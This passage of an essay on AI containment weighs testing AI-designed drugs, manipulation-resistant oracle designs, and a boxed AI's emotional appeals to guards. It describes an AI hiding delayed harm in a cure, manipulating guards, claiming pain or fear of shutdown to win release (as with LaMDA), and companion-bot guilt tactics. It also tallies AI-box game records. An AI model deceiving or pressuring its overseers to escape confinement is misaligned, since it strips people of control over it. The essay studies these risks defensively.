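Once the keepers have a molecule, people can make and test it without trusting the AI. Laboratories already test AI designs this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes small proteins that the models designed to attach to five targets in the human body. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that OpenAI's laboratory partner made and tested 322 of these proteins, and 35 attached. One target accounted for more than half of the successes, and another for only one.

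Specialised biology models helped with this work by writing protein sequences and filtering out weak candidates before the laboratory made anything. In a similar experiment, Anthropic had its Claude models design proteins for 16 targets, with no human decisions at the design stage. Each campaign took 24 to 48 hours. Two independent laboratories made every design exactly as delivered. The models found a working protein for 14 of the 15 targets that gave readable results.

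These are good conditions for checking an AI's work. The laboratory can measure whether a protein attaches to its target, and the AI cannot change the result by persuasion. About nine in ten of the OpenAI designs failed, and the tests caught the failures before any patient was involved. But a protein that attaches may still do nothing against a disease, and it may be toxic. As Faisal notes, OpenAI published no data on potency or toxicity.

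A clinical trial addresses those questions by giving the treatment to some patients and comparing them with others who do not get it. It is good at detecting harms that are common, appear soon and are of a kind the investigators look for. When none of n patients suffers a particular harm, investigators can estimate how common it might still be with the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate at 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces this rule of thumb back to 1975 in the medical literature.

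The rule follows from a calculation. If each patient has a probability p of suffering the harm, the chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers serious harm is therefore compatible with a rate of about 0.1%.

Many trials are smaller than that. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned to follow 1,250 patients. Even if none of them had developed liver problems, the true rate could have been as high as 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they added a comparison group to check whether the drug caused more than the usual number. Such comparisons matter even more in cancer trials, where many patients are already very ill and some will die whatever the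 drug does.

For a real cancer cure, a hidden 0.1% rate of serious harm would be acceptable. Doctors diagnose roughly 20 million new cancers a year, so the drug would seriously harm about 20,000 people a year while preventing millions of deaths. The keepers should worry more about harm that appears after the trial ends, or only under conditions the trial did not include.

Ordinary medicines can cause such harm too. Doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, from the 1940s onwards, but did not recognise until 1971 that it had caused a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters. ICH, which coordinates drug-testing standards between regulators, notes that some serious harms may appear only after more than six months of treatment. Under its guideline for the long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life, ICH accepts a group of 100 patients treated for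 at least a year. By the rule of three, if none of those 100 suffers a particular harm within the year, the rate could still be 3%. The trial provides no direct evidence about harm that begins in the tenth year.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that reviewers who read that a drug caused no serious harm should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. With a drug from the alien AI, unlike an ordinary drug, they would also have to ask whether its designer meant the trial to miss the harm. An AI that knew how humans test medicines could look for a molecule that causes harm only after any trial would have ended, or only in combination with something people will encounter later. The 0.1% limit would then be meaningless, because the rate of harm could be zero during the trial and 100% afterwards.

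It may be hard to build such a delay into a small molecule, which has only a few dozen atoms and no room for anything like a clock. Damage that builds up over years seems more feasible. A nanobot could presumably contain a timer, and people who did not understand its design could not find it.

The worst possible outcome also depends on how many people take the treatment. If every new cancer patient took a drug that killed ten years later, about 200 million people would have taken it before the first deaths. It would be the worst medical disaster in history, but humanity would survive. A drug against ageing would be much more dangerous, because nearly everyone would want it. This counts against the offers that make running the AI look most attractive, such as a cure for every disease. Doctors could limit the danger by starting with patients who have only months to live, who have little to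 lose from harm that appears years later, and by leaving a large part of the population untreated for decades. But a cure that spreads from person to person would also reach the people left untreated.

### Oracles without a motive to manipulate

Tests and short answers restrict an AI regardless of its goals. Armstrong's later paper with O'Rorke, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), instead proposes two designs for oracles that have no reason to manipulate their users. Each design depends on a reward, a number that the system acts to make as large as possible.

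The first is for predictions, which may come true because of how people react to them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to become true may phrase it so that it becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who ask about future dangers want a prediction that leads them to prevent those dangers.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. It works as follows:

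1. The oracle writes down its answer o about some future quantity F.
2. A random device occasionally erases the answer before anyone sees it.
3. If the device erases the answer, people wait until they can observe F, and an automatic system scores the answer.
4. If the device does not erase it, people read and use the answer, and the oracle gets no reward whether it was right or wrong.

As a formula, the reward is

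R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the highest expected score by stating its honest expectation. Since it earns points only when nobody reads the answer, it gains nothing by influencing readers.

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the device erased the prediction, a company made its basic profit. When people read it, the company made 70% of its basic profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company with a basic profit of 6 and a prediction of 6 therefore made 7.8. An oracle rewarded for being right after people had read its answer could predict 10.5, and the company would then make 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, the profit without its influence. Its error went to zero when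 nobody read the prediction, but not when people did.

This method can go wrong if people run several oracles. If the device erases one oracle's answer but people read another's, the first oracle is predicting a world that the second has influenced, and its users do not get the answer they wanted. Another drawback is that the oracle learns only from answers that people never see. The 2021 design changes this by erasing answers only inside the oracle's planning model.

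The counterfactual oracle is a poor choice for finding a new cure. If the device erases an answer that names a new molecule, nobody makes the molecule, so nobody can test it and score the answer. The design suits questions about drugs that people will test anyway. Researchers could ask how many patients will survive in a planned trial, and if the device erases the answer, they run the trial and score the prediction. After enough accurate predictions, they could use the oracle to decide which of their own candidate drugs to try first. This would bring cures sooner, but only ones that humans had already thought of.

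The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, may only choose from a list of answers that its users consider safe. In one example, L is a list of companies and the oracle picks the one whose shares it expects to do best over the next week. Its reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank that the chosen company reaches. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The reward must also be episodic, which means that the oracle cares only about its score for the current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are safe one by one but dangerous together.

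People read every answer from this oracle, so they should not ask it questions for which a prediction can make itself true. Share prices are a risky subject because investors may buy whatever the oracle names. A prediction has almost no effect on whether a molecule kills tumour cells, so the low-bandwidth oracle is much better suited to finding a cure than to predicting share prices. Armstrong and O'Rorke also describe a way to score it when success is hard to judge. The oracle would choose from a list of research projects, and people could fund both its choice and a random project from the list, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. They would allow a purely subjective judgement of "better", but an oracle could then earn points by impressing the judges. Laboratory measurements avoid this, at least if the people who make them do not know which candidate the oracle chose.

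Because every answer must be scored before the next question is asked, the keepers also cannot use the 126-answer search for a molecule. Nobody can check in a laboratory whether the cure lies in the first third of 10^60 molecules, so the keepers could not judge any answer until they had nearly all of them. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn about this with an example. People trust messages of up to 5 bits but want a 10-bit answer, so they ask two oracles for half of it each. If they cannot check the halves separately, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

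Five bits are enough to choose from a list of 32. But if researchers draw up a shortlist of 32 molecules, they have already supplied about 194 of the 199 bits needed to single out one molecule in 10^60, and the oracle adds little. They could do better by building the molecule up in stages. At each stage, they would propose 32 small changes to the current molecule, let the oracle choose one, and measure whether the new version attaches to its target more strongly. Forty stages would provide 200 bits, enough in principle to single out the molecule, and the researchers would have checked every step. But this assumes that a series of small changes can lead to the cure with a measurable improvement each time, which may often be false.

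Both designs work only if the builders decide what the oracle wants, and the alien program arrives with goals that its senders gave it. The keepers can still erase one answer in a hundred and score it, but a program that does not care about the score can write the other ninety-nine to influence its readers. They can also make it choose each answer from a list of 32, which limits how much information the answer can carry. But they cannot make the reward episodic, so the program may plan across all forty stages. Restarting it after each answer wipes its memory but leaves its goals in place. Copies with the same goals could each contribute to one plan without communicating, if they can tell from the question which stage the keepers have reached.

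The laboratory measurements would still be valid, because they do not depend on the program's goals. The keepers would know that each version of the molecule attached more strongly than the last, but not why the program chose it over the other 31. The program may also refuse to choose from their lists until they offer it more computing power.

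## Emotional appeals to a single guard

The AI can also make its offer to one person. Hippke and Learned imagine it telling a guard at night that his daughter is dying from cancer and that he can have the cure "for the small price of...". They leave the sentence unfinished and never name the price.

A sensibly designed base would not let any single guard free the AI. A guard could still do it small favours, such as passing on a message or leaving a conversation out of his report, and enough of these could lead to its release.

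The paper also mentions an AI that expresses pain. Even if the guard has no sick child and the AI expresses no pain, the guard may feel guilty about the strangers who die while the AI stays in its box, or become attached to it over months of conversation.

| Appeal | What the AI tells the guard | What he may feel | What it asks him to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | It can save his daughter | Fear of losing her | Make a private bargain |
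| Guilt | Patients die every day while it is confined | Responsibility for their deaths | Relax the rules for the patients' sake |
| Pity | It suffers in the box | Compassion for the AI | Ease its confinement or end it |
| Attachment | It values his company | Friendship or love | Do favours and keep secrets |

### The dying daughter

The AI arrives knowing nothing about humans, so it can use the daughter's illness only if somebody tells it about her. The keepers can forbid personal talk and have a colleague read every conversation the next morning. They can also pick guards whose families are healthy, but not all of them will stay that way. Doctors diagnose cancer in about one person in 415 each year. If twenty guards have ten close relatives each, they could expect about five diagnoses among those relatives in ten years.

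A guard who accepts the bargain takes a large risk even from his own point of view. He has to do his part before he knows whether the cure works, because a girl with weeks to live cannot wait for the results of a trial. Doing the AI a small favour is safer than releasing it, because the AI will still need him afterwards. But once he has broken the rules, the AI can threaten to tell his superiors, and he may go on helping it out of fear.

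A guard who releases the AI to save his dying daughter is hard to call wicked. Most people believe that parents may put their own children first, and many would think badly of a father who did not. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. Williams argued that if the man stops to work out whether morality permits him to choose her, he has had "one thought too many". The bargain looks even better for the daughter. She will certainly die without the cure, so if the cure is real, even a 50% chance that the AI kills everyone leaves her with a 50% chance of living.

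However, the man in Williams's example endangers nobody by saving his wife, because the other person was already in danger. By releasing the AI, the guard would expose 8.3 billion people to a new risk. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would amount to about eight expected deaths, against one life saved. At Hippke's 1%, he would have to value his daughter's life as highly as 83 million others. Those people have parents and children too, so they have the same reason to want him to refuse.

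He could answer that the cure would save other people's daughters as well. If so, that is an argument for an open trade, where all the keepers could discuss it and doctors could test the results, but it doesn't justify a secret one.

Other professions deal with this kind of conflict by giving the decision to someone else. A judge does not hear her own son's case, and surgeons generally avoid operating on their children. The keepers could relieve any guard whose close relative falls seriously ill. They could also promise in advance that such relatives will be among the first patients in any trial. The daughter would be a suitable early patient anyway because she is so close to death. Her father would then have an honest way to get her the cure, as long as the keepers were willing to trade for it. If they had decided never to trade, he could save her only by breaking the rules, and the private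 bargain would tempt him most.

### Guilt over strangers

Cancer kills about 27,000 people a day. The AI can tell a guard that today's victims would have lived if he had let it help, and ask him to relax the rules for the sake of tomorrow's patients. It could give him the number or describe one patient with a name and a family.

Many psychologists would have expected the single patient to move him more, because people tend to be more willing to help a particular person than people who appear only as statistics. This is called the identifiable victim effect. For *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at an American university five dollars each to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Some letters contained statistics about hunger in Africa, while others showed a little girl and described her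 situation. Readers of the girl's story gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for readers of the statistics.

To test whether knowing about the effect changes it, the researchers had half of the participants first read a paragraph explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Their gifts to the girl fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics barely changed, at $1.26. If this result were reliable, keepers could protect their guards against sad stories by having them read a similar paragraph, although this would make the guards less generous to individuals without making them more generous to people described by statistics.

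But the effect may not exist. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Maier and colleagues tried to reproduce the study in 2024 and failed. In the original experiment, the difference between the girl and the statistics explained about 6% of the variation in donations. In the replication it explained almost none, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was only 0.3%.

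*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants. Pictures and personal stories made people feel more but did not increase the amounts they said they would give. In one study, a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer aroused stronger feelings than a description of a hospital's work, but its readers offered less money. The donations were hypothetical, so emotion may have influenced people less than it would in a real decision. People offered more when the researchers asked them to rate their feelings before deciding on an amount.

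A stranger's story can therefore move a guard deeply without changing what he does. These experiments provide little evidence about the guard with a dying daughter, because their victims were all strangers, and a father cares about his child without being shown a photograph.

The appeal to guilt also includes an argument that doesn't depend on sympathy. If the cure is real, people are dying who could be saved, and even a guard who feels nothing should take their deaths into account. He can resist the appeal by remembering why the rules were made, and that the people who wrote them already knew delay would cause deaths. His distress adds nothing to what they knew. If the AI gives him a new argument, he can pass it on to them.

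### An AI that says it suffers

Hippke and Learned ask whether it is ethical to imprison a sentient being that expresses incredible pain because of small manufacturing errors in its box. In this case the AI offers the guard nothing, and compassion would be his reason for helping it.

People respond to machines that plead. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching ...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities and playing a question game with a small humanlike robot called Nao. A voice over a loudspeaker then said they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the cases, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared.

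Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Those who switched it off despite the plea took ten seconds on average to try, about twice as long as people who heard no plea. Some people said they left the robot on because they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others said they were curious, were afraid of doing something wrong, or had a choice.

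People in the robot experiment had to press a button to override the robot's plea, whereas a guard on the Moon base can refuse the AI's plea for release by doing nothing. The experiment is closer to the situation of the guard who is supposed to set off the fusion bombs, because he has to act against something that begs for its life. If three guards in ten would not do it, the bombs are a much weaker safeguard than they seem.

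Orders can overcome this reluctance. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter urges people to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. When the learner was a robot, every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the corresponding experiment with a human, even though they showed compassion for the robot and were visibly uncomfortable. Nao's users were only given permission to switch it off.

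Unexpectedly, people took longer to try to switch the robot off if it had been dry and businesslike before the plea (14 seconds) than if it had chatted and joked (6 seconds). Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with people's impression of a machine doing a task. Keepers who limit an oracle to technical answers may therefore leave their guards less prepared for such a plea. They might do better to choose guards who dislike robots, since the plea did not noticeably slow people with strongly negative attitudes toward them.

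Nao spoke from a script, whereas a language model can respond to whatever a person says. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had long conversations with LaMDA, a language model he was testing for the company. It told him it had a deep fear of being turned off. Lemoine concluded that it was sentient, found a lawyer to represent it, and told his story to the *Washington Post*. Google put him on leave and later dismissed him. The company said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else making such claims. Today's models are far more capable, but even this early one persuaded someone who understood the technology to break his employer's rules on its behalf.

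An AI's plea is weak evidence that it is suffering. An AI in pain would probably say so, but so might one that feels nothing and stands to gain from release. A guard has no generally accepted test for distinguishing the two, so he cannot dismiss the plea either. If the AI does suffer, its keepers have seriously wronged it, because they built the box and chose to run the program.

The wrong that Hippke and Learned describe calls for repair, though, not release. If faulty parts cause the pain, the keepers owe the AI better parts. But only the AI can tell them where it hurts, so it could use the repairs to get the hardware it wants. The keepers could avoid this by pausing the program while they look for the fault themselves. If they save its memory, they can resume it later.

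If confinement itself makes the AI suffer, better parts will not help. It may have done nothing wrong, and the keepers would be imprisoning it for what it might do. Public health authorities have faced a similar problem with people. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without being ill herself, and the city confined her in 1907. The city released her in 1910 after she promised to stop working as a cook. She broke the promise, and in 1915 investigators traced an outbreak at a maternity hospital to her. She spent the remaining 23 years of her life in quarantine.

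Mallon had committed no crime when the city first locked her up, and the city arguably treated her too harshly. But the people she infected mattered too, and her promise did not protect them. A defensible quarantine is no stricter than the danger requires and as comfortable as the authorities can make it. On the Moon, the keepers would owe the AI relief from pain and an honest effort to find out whether it is safe, but not release on request, because billions of people who had no part in building the box would bear the risk.

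The AI's possible suffering is a better argument against switching it on than for releasing it. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously should hesitate to create a prisoner they may never be able to let out.

### Attachment

A guard who has talked with the AI every night for a year may come to see it as a friend. He might then do things for it that he would never do for money, and keep its secrets from his colleagues.

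Companies that offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners already profit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports 1,200 brief chats in which a language model talked with the bots on six such apps and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some bots complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others claimed they would suffer if left alone. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

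De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, after which the bot gave one of six replies. On average, people stayed for another 16 seconds after a friendly farewell, 42 seconds if the bot said it existed only for them and needed them, and 98 seconds if it said it wanted to tell them one more thing.

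Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed when the bot had something more to say, and anger explained some of the extra messages that the manipulative answers provoked. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain the difference. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative answer, and three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. One person who had received the needy plea replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but more than half of that group were polite.

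These people had known the bot for 15 minutes, so the experiment shows how they treat a needy stranger, and chatting for an extra half minute is a much smaller concession than letting an AI out of its box. The result for curiosity seems more relevant to the Moon case. Curiosity held people longer than any other tactic, and the keepers ran the program because they were curious about what it would say.

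Stronger attachment shows when people lose a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues describe users of the companion app Replika reporting something like grief after the company removed its erotic role-play feature. Users of other chatbots have campaigned to keep a discontinued model running.

Human prisons provide evidence that staff can become attached enough to prisoners to break the law. In June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. The state Inspector General's 150-page report on the escape drew on more than 175 interviews, including with Sweat and with an employee who had helped him, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*.

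WTSP, an American television station, summarised the Inspector General's findings. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who ran the tailor shop where the prisoners worked, had a sexual relationship with Matt, wrote love notes to Sweat, and smuggled in tools for them. Gene Palmer, a veteran officer, trusted the two men and did them favours in return for paintings they made for him and his family. The Inspector General called Mitchell's conduct willful and criminal, and Palmer's reckless.

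Neither of them had to unlock a gate. Mitchell had also agreed to drive the getaway car but backed out at the end. By then, the men already had what they needed to escape. Similarly, a guard who would refuse the AI's final request may already have granted enough earlier ones for it to escape.

The escape also depended on months of neglect by other staff. Sweat left his cell on 85 nights. Officers should have made more than 400 checks in that time, and the Inspector General found that any one of them, done properly, would have exposed the plot. Officers must have neglected the checks almost completely, because if they had done even one in a hundred properly, at random, the chance of missing Sweat every time would have been below 2%. Nobody searched Mitchell's bag either, although the rules required it. She had a reputation for getting too close to prisoners, but a supervisor testified that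 staff shortages had left no alternative to putting her in charge of the shop.

The neglect continued after the scandal. BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) reports that a new investigation still found security lapses three years later.

Escapes like this are rare. Matt and Sweat were two of about 53,000 prisoners held by New York at the time. The Inspector General compared their escape with one twelve years earlier from Elmira, another of the state's maximum-security prisons. Most people whom US prisons count as escaped have walked away from low-security sites or failed to return from leave.

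Prisoners probably win over staff much more often than they escape, since most favours lead to nothing worse than smuggled goods. But nobody knows how many prisoners try, so we can't use the Clinton case to estimate how likely a given guard is to give in. The danger from an AI may be smaller, because it has only text and can't offer a physical relationship, or greater, because it could be superhumanly good at conversation, unlike Matt and Sweat. A state can also tolerate one such escape every decade or so, but a single escape by the AI could destroy the Moon base.

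### What a calm guard expects of himself

If the keepers ask their guards beforehand, most will probably say they would refuse all four appeals. They may be wrong, because people in a calm state tend to underestimate how much strong feelings will change what they want and do. The economist George Loewenstein calls this a hot-cold empathy gap.

*Changing Places*, a review by Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), explains that feelings narrow people's attention, make events seem closer, affect how they interpret unclear facts and push them towards particular actions. People notice little of this while it happens. In one study in the review, researchers asked people at a gym whether thirst or hunger would bother them more if they were lost in the woods without food or water. Of those asked before exercising, 61% said thirst, compared with 92% of those asked afterwards. Even a role-play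 can produce strong feelings, as some players of the AI-box game have reported.

The same gap affects the people who choose the guards, because they predict how others will behave partly by imagining themselves in their place. Long experience can make these predictions worse. People who copied out a joke five times found it less funny than people who copied it once, and they also expected others to find it less funny on a first hearing. A veteran who has heard the AI's pleas a hundred times could underestimate how strongly they will affect a new guard.

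However, strong feelings can also stop people from acting. In another experiment that Van Boven and colleagues describe, researchers offered people $5 to dance in front of an audience to Rick James's "Super Freak". Of those who only imagined the offer, 31% thought they would accept, but only 8% of those who got a real offer did. Embarrassment held people back much more than they expected. A guard who has imagined freeing the AI may likewise find he can't bring himself to do it.

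Fear is the most obvious feeling that would help a guard follow the rules. A guard who believes that the AI could kill his family will not easily help it, and if he has other children, his love for them strengthens his refusal. Loyalty to his colleagues also helps, since he would have to lie to people he eats breakfast with, and so does stubbornness. When the companion bot wrote that it was grabbing people by the arm to stop them leaving, about a third of those who replied showed discomfort or hostility. An AI that pushes too hard could therefore lose a guard it might have persuaded with patience.

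These feelings can mislead a guard too. A frightened guard might destroy an AI that has done nothing wrong, and a stubborn one might ignore a good reason to change the rules. Loyalty can also shift from colleagues to a prisoner, as it did at Clinton.

The keepers can make the outcome depend less on a guard's state of mind by delaying every concession. If nothing he agrees to takes effect for a week, he has time to change his mind and others have time to object. This should work fairly well against sudden pity or guilt. It works badly in the case that Hippke and Learned chose, because the guard's daughter may not live another week, and if she does, he will be no calmer by then.

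## What the AI-box games show

Yudkowsky wrote in July 2002 that the point of the AI-box game was to show that people "are wrong" when they feel certain no argument could make them release an AI. He kept hearing this claim that year from people who planned to confine a powerful AI until it had convinced them it was friendly. They could not imagine anything that even a superhuman AI might say to change their minds. A guard may feel equally certain, since he can always just say no.

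### The rules

The two players talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper may decide beforehand to refuse whatever happens. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small sum ($10 in the first game and $20 in the second). The AI player may promise anything inside the story but nothing outside it, so real bribes and threats break the rules. A release counts only if the gatekeeper chooses it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper must keep talking, but may be illogical or step out of character, and settles any dispute about the rules. Afterwards both players keep the conversation secret unless they agree to publish it.

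Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules only after the first two games. Before those games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He says he followed the AI player's rules anyway, and that he wishes he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules earlier.

The rules cover a demand for a cure. If the gatekeeper insists that the AI first cure cancer, the AI player can reply "here's a cure for cancer", and both players then treat the cure as real. The AI player reports the results of every test, so the gatekeeper cannot announce that the cure killed all the patients. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. The game comes fairly close to Hippke and Learned's scenario if the players use the optional backstory, in which the AI was decoded from an interstellar signal.

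Real keepers could have a laboratory test the cure, and a guard who asked for a week's delay would actually get it. The game removes both protections and leaves only the gatekeeper's willingness to keep refusing. Yudkowsky had a good reason to remove them, because no human player can supply a cure for cancer, and a gatekeeper who demanded a real one would end the game. But when a gatekeeper gives in, we learn little about whether tests and delays would have helped.

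The game's rules don't enforce bargains, so a gatekeeper can accept the cure and still keep the AI in the box.

### Who won

In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced the first two games, which he had played against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. Both released him. He later played three more against people who offered to bet thousands of dollars that he could not get out. He won the first and lost the other two. *AI-box experiment*, a hostile wiki article, quotes his account of the later games and criticizes his official page for still listing only the two early wins.

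Other people have also played the game. Bloom and Multicore report in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times, with no time limit, against people he approached himself. They write that he and Yudkowsky got out on "many - but not all" occasions, but they don't give a separate count for Corwin.

A LessWrong member who calls himself Tuxedage played several games in 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes one game he won as the gatekeeper and one he won as the AI. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* then describes two losses as the AI and gives his overall record as three wins and three losses.

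In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), a software engineer who writes as Datawitch describes a game against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch at first saw no reason to play, because the outcome seemed certain.

| AI player | Date | Gatekeeper | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | March 2002 | Nathan Russell | AI player pays $10 if he fails | Released |
| Yudkowsky | July 2002 | David McFadzean | AI player pays $20 if he fails | Released after about four hours |
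| Yudkowsky | Later | Three people who offered high stakes | Up to $5,000 | One release, two refusals |
| Corwin | 26 games | People he approached | Not known | "Many - but not all" released |
| Tuxedage | January 2013 | One player | Not known | Refused |
| Tuxedage | September 2013 | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more for a release | Released |
| Tuxedage | September 2013 | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 for a release | Refused after two and a half hours |
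| Tuxedage | September 2013 | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 for a release | Refused after five hours |
| Tuxedage | By the end of 2013 | Two more games | Not known | Both released |
| Ra | 2024 | Datawitch | None | Released after about four hours |

Corwin's series would be by far the most informative if anyone could establish its result. A reader of Tuxedage's report recalled a set of games, possibly Corwin's, in which everyone released the AI except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who thought the field of artificial intelligence immoral and refused to discuss the matter further. But the reader called this memory "extremely fallible", so it isn't reliable enough to show how often the AI was released.

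McFadzean and Datawitch both gave in after the two-hour minimum, when a gatekeeper is free to leave but the game continues for as long as the AI player can keep them talking. Yudkowsky told the mailing list that the McFadzean game took around four hours, and Datawitch also stayed about two hours longer than the rules required. Alexei had to leave soon after the minimum time, and Tuxedage thinks he might have won if Alexei had stayed. Ending every conversation at a fixed time might therefore be an easy way to protect a guard. However, the anonymous gatekeeper talked for five hours and still refused, and an AI on the Moon could resume the conversation the next night.

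### What five games can tell us about a rate

Yudkowsky won three games out of five (60%). If we treat these games as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for his true success rate runs from about 15% to about 95%. A player who normally won 15% of his games would win three or more out of five only about one time in forty, and a player who normally won 95% would win three or fewer about as rarely.

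Even this very wide range overstates what we know, because the calculation assumes that the chance of release was the same in every game and that the gatekeepers were typical of some larger group. But the stakes rose from $10 to thousands of dollars, and the gatekeepers were volunteers from a small circle of people interested in superhuman AI. Yudkowsky also stopped playing after two losses in a row, so his results depend partly on when he chose to stop. And he played the AI in all five games, so they provide hardly any information about how other people would do, let alone a machine.

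The players' forecasts were not reliable either. Tuxedage gave himself a 90% chance against Alexei and an 85% chance against the anonymous gatekeeper. He lost both games, which would have had only a 1.5% chance of happening if both forecasts had been right. He made the first forecast before agreeing to a rule change that made his task harder. His confidence also fits badly with his advice to gatekeepers earlier that month, when he wrote that they should win by default and that any exception was a "statistical anomaly".

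The two gatekeepers had put the AI player's chances of winning at 2% and below 1%. They won, but both said they had come close to releasing him, and afterwards they thought he would beat an average person 80% and 90% of the time. One of them, Alexei, concluded that he had been wrong to treat his own failure to think of a persuasive argument as evidence that nobody else could find one.

### What it felt like

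Datawitch felt like someone who had "just run a social marathon" and lay slumped over the desk until Ra knocked on the door. Tuxedage described days of emotional upheaval after losing to Alexei, and some of the methods he invented disgusted him. The gatekeeper who beat him in January 2013 also found the game emotionally wrecking. Yudkowsky stopped playing after his two losses because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

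Not everyone reacted this way. Russell Wallace, one of the two gatekeepers who beat Yudkowsky, said he had taken the question of release seriously, "but at no point was I on the verge of doing it". People who found the game dull have less reason to write about it, so the published accounts probably exaggerate how harrowing it usually is.

Tuxedage considers sympathy the gatekeeper's main weakness, whether for the fictional AI or for the person playing it. He advises people never to play against friends, because a friend knows more about them and they care more about the friend. Ra had both advantages over Datawitch because they shared a home. A guard who has talked with the AI every night for a year would be in a similar position to Datawitch. But Tuxedage found that familiarity can also help the gatekeeper, since Alexei already knew something of how he argued.

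People playing the AI also hold back. Tuxedage kept one method in reserve that he was uncomfortable even thinking about. SoundLogic, who had released him without it, said it would have worked if done well, but would have left SoundLogic seriously upset with him for a long time. A boxed AI that expects never to need its guard again may have nothing to lose that compares to a human player's friendship or reputation.

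SoundLogic came to regret releasing the AI. When other forum members asked whether the decision still seemed right, SoundLogic replied that the answer would be more interesting in a week or so, and later answered no. SoundLogic called the willingness to release the AI a phase, and thought "spur of the moment" was not quite the right description because it had lasted for some time.

This is one person's account of one game, but it supports delaying every concession, since SoundLogic would have withdrawn the release a week or two later.

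### Imaginary dangers and imaginary cures

The most common objection is that nothing is at stake, because the gatekeeper knows that agreeing to release the AI won't free a real machine or kill anyone. One commenter on Datawitch's post asked how letting Ra out could show anything about what Datawitch would do with an AI that might really be malign.

The objection is right that the danger in the games is imaginary, but so is the benefit. The AI player's cure saves nobody, and the gatekeeper has no dying daughter. Hippke and Learned's guard has much stronger reasons than any player both to refuse and to accept, and the games do not show which would weigh more with him.

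Playing for real money gives the gatekeeper a small reason to refuse, with no matching reason to release the AI. Yudkowsky won both games in which he risked $10 or $20, but only one of the three with high stakes. Tuxedage lost both games in which a release would have cost the gatekeeper $750. These results suggest that a real cost makes people refuse more firmly, but the evidence is weak. If Yudkowsky's three wins had fallen at random among his five games, he would have won both low-stakes games 30% of the time.

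The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in a high-stakes game later said they had tried to be indifferent to the money and had played mainly to see how he would get out. They doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious reason outside the game to win, and they still favour boxing AIs where it makes sense.

Under Datawitch's post, two commenters each offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could get them to release the AI. An AI player who succeeded more than about 9% of the time would profit from such a bet on average. One person who had been talking about ways to manipulate people declined because they expected to lose. High stakes clearly do not attract many confident AI players. However, refusing the bet does not prove that a player thinks the chances are below 9%, since few people want to risk $1,000 on an unpleasant evening.

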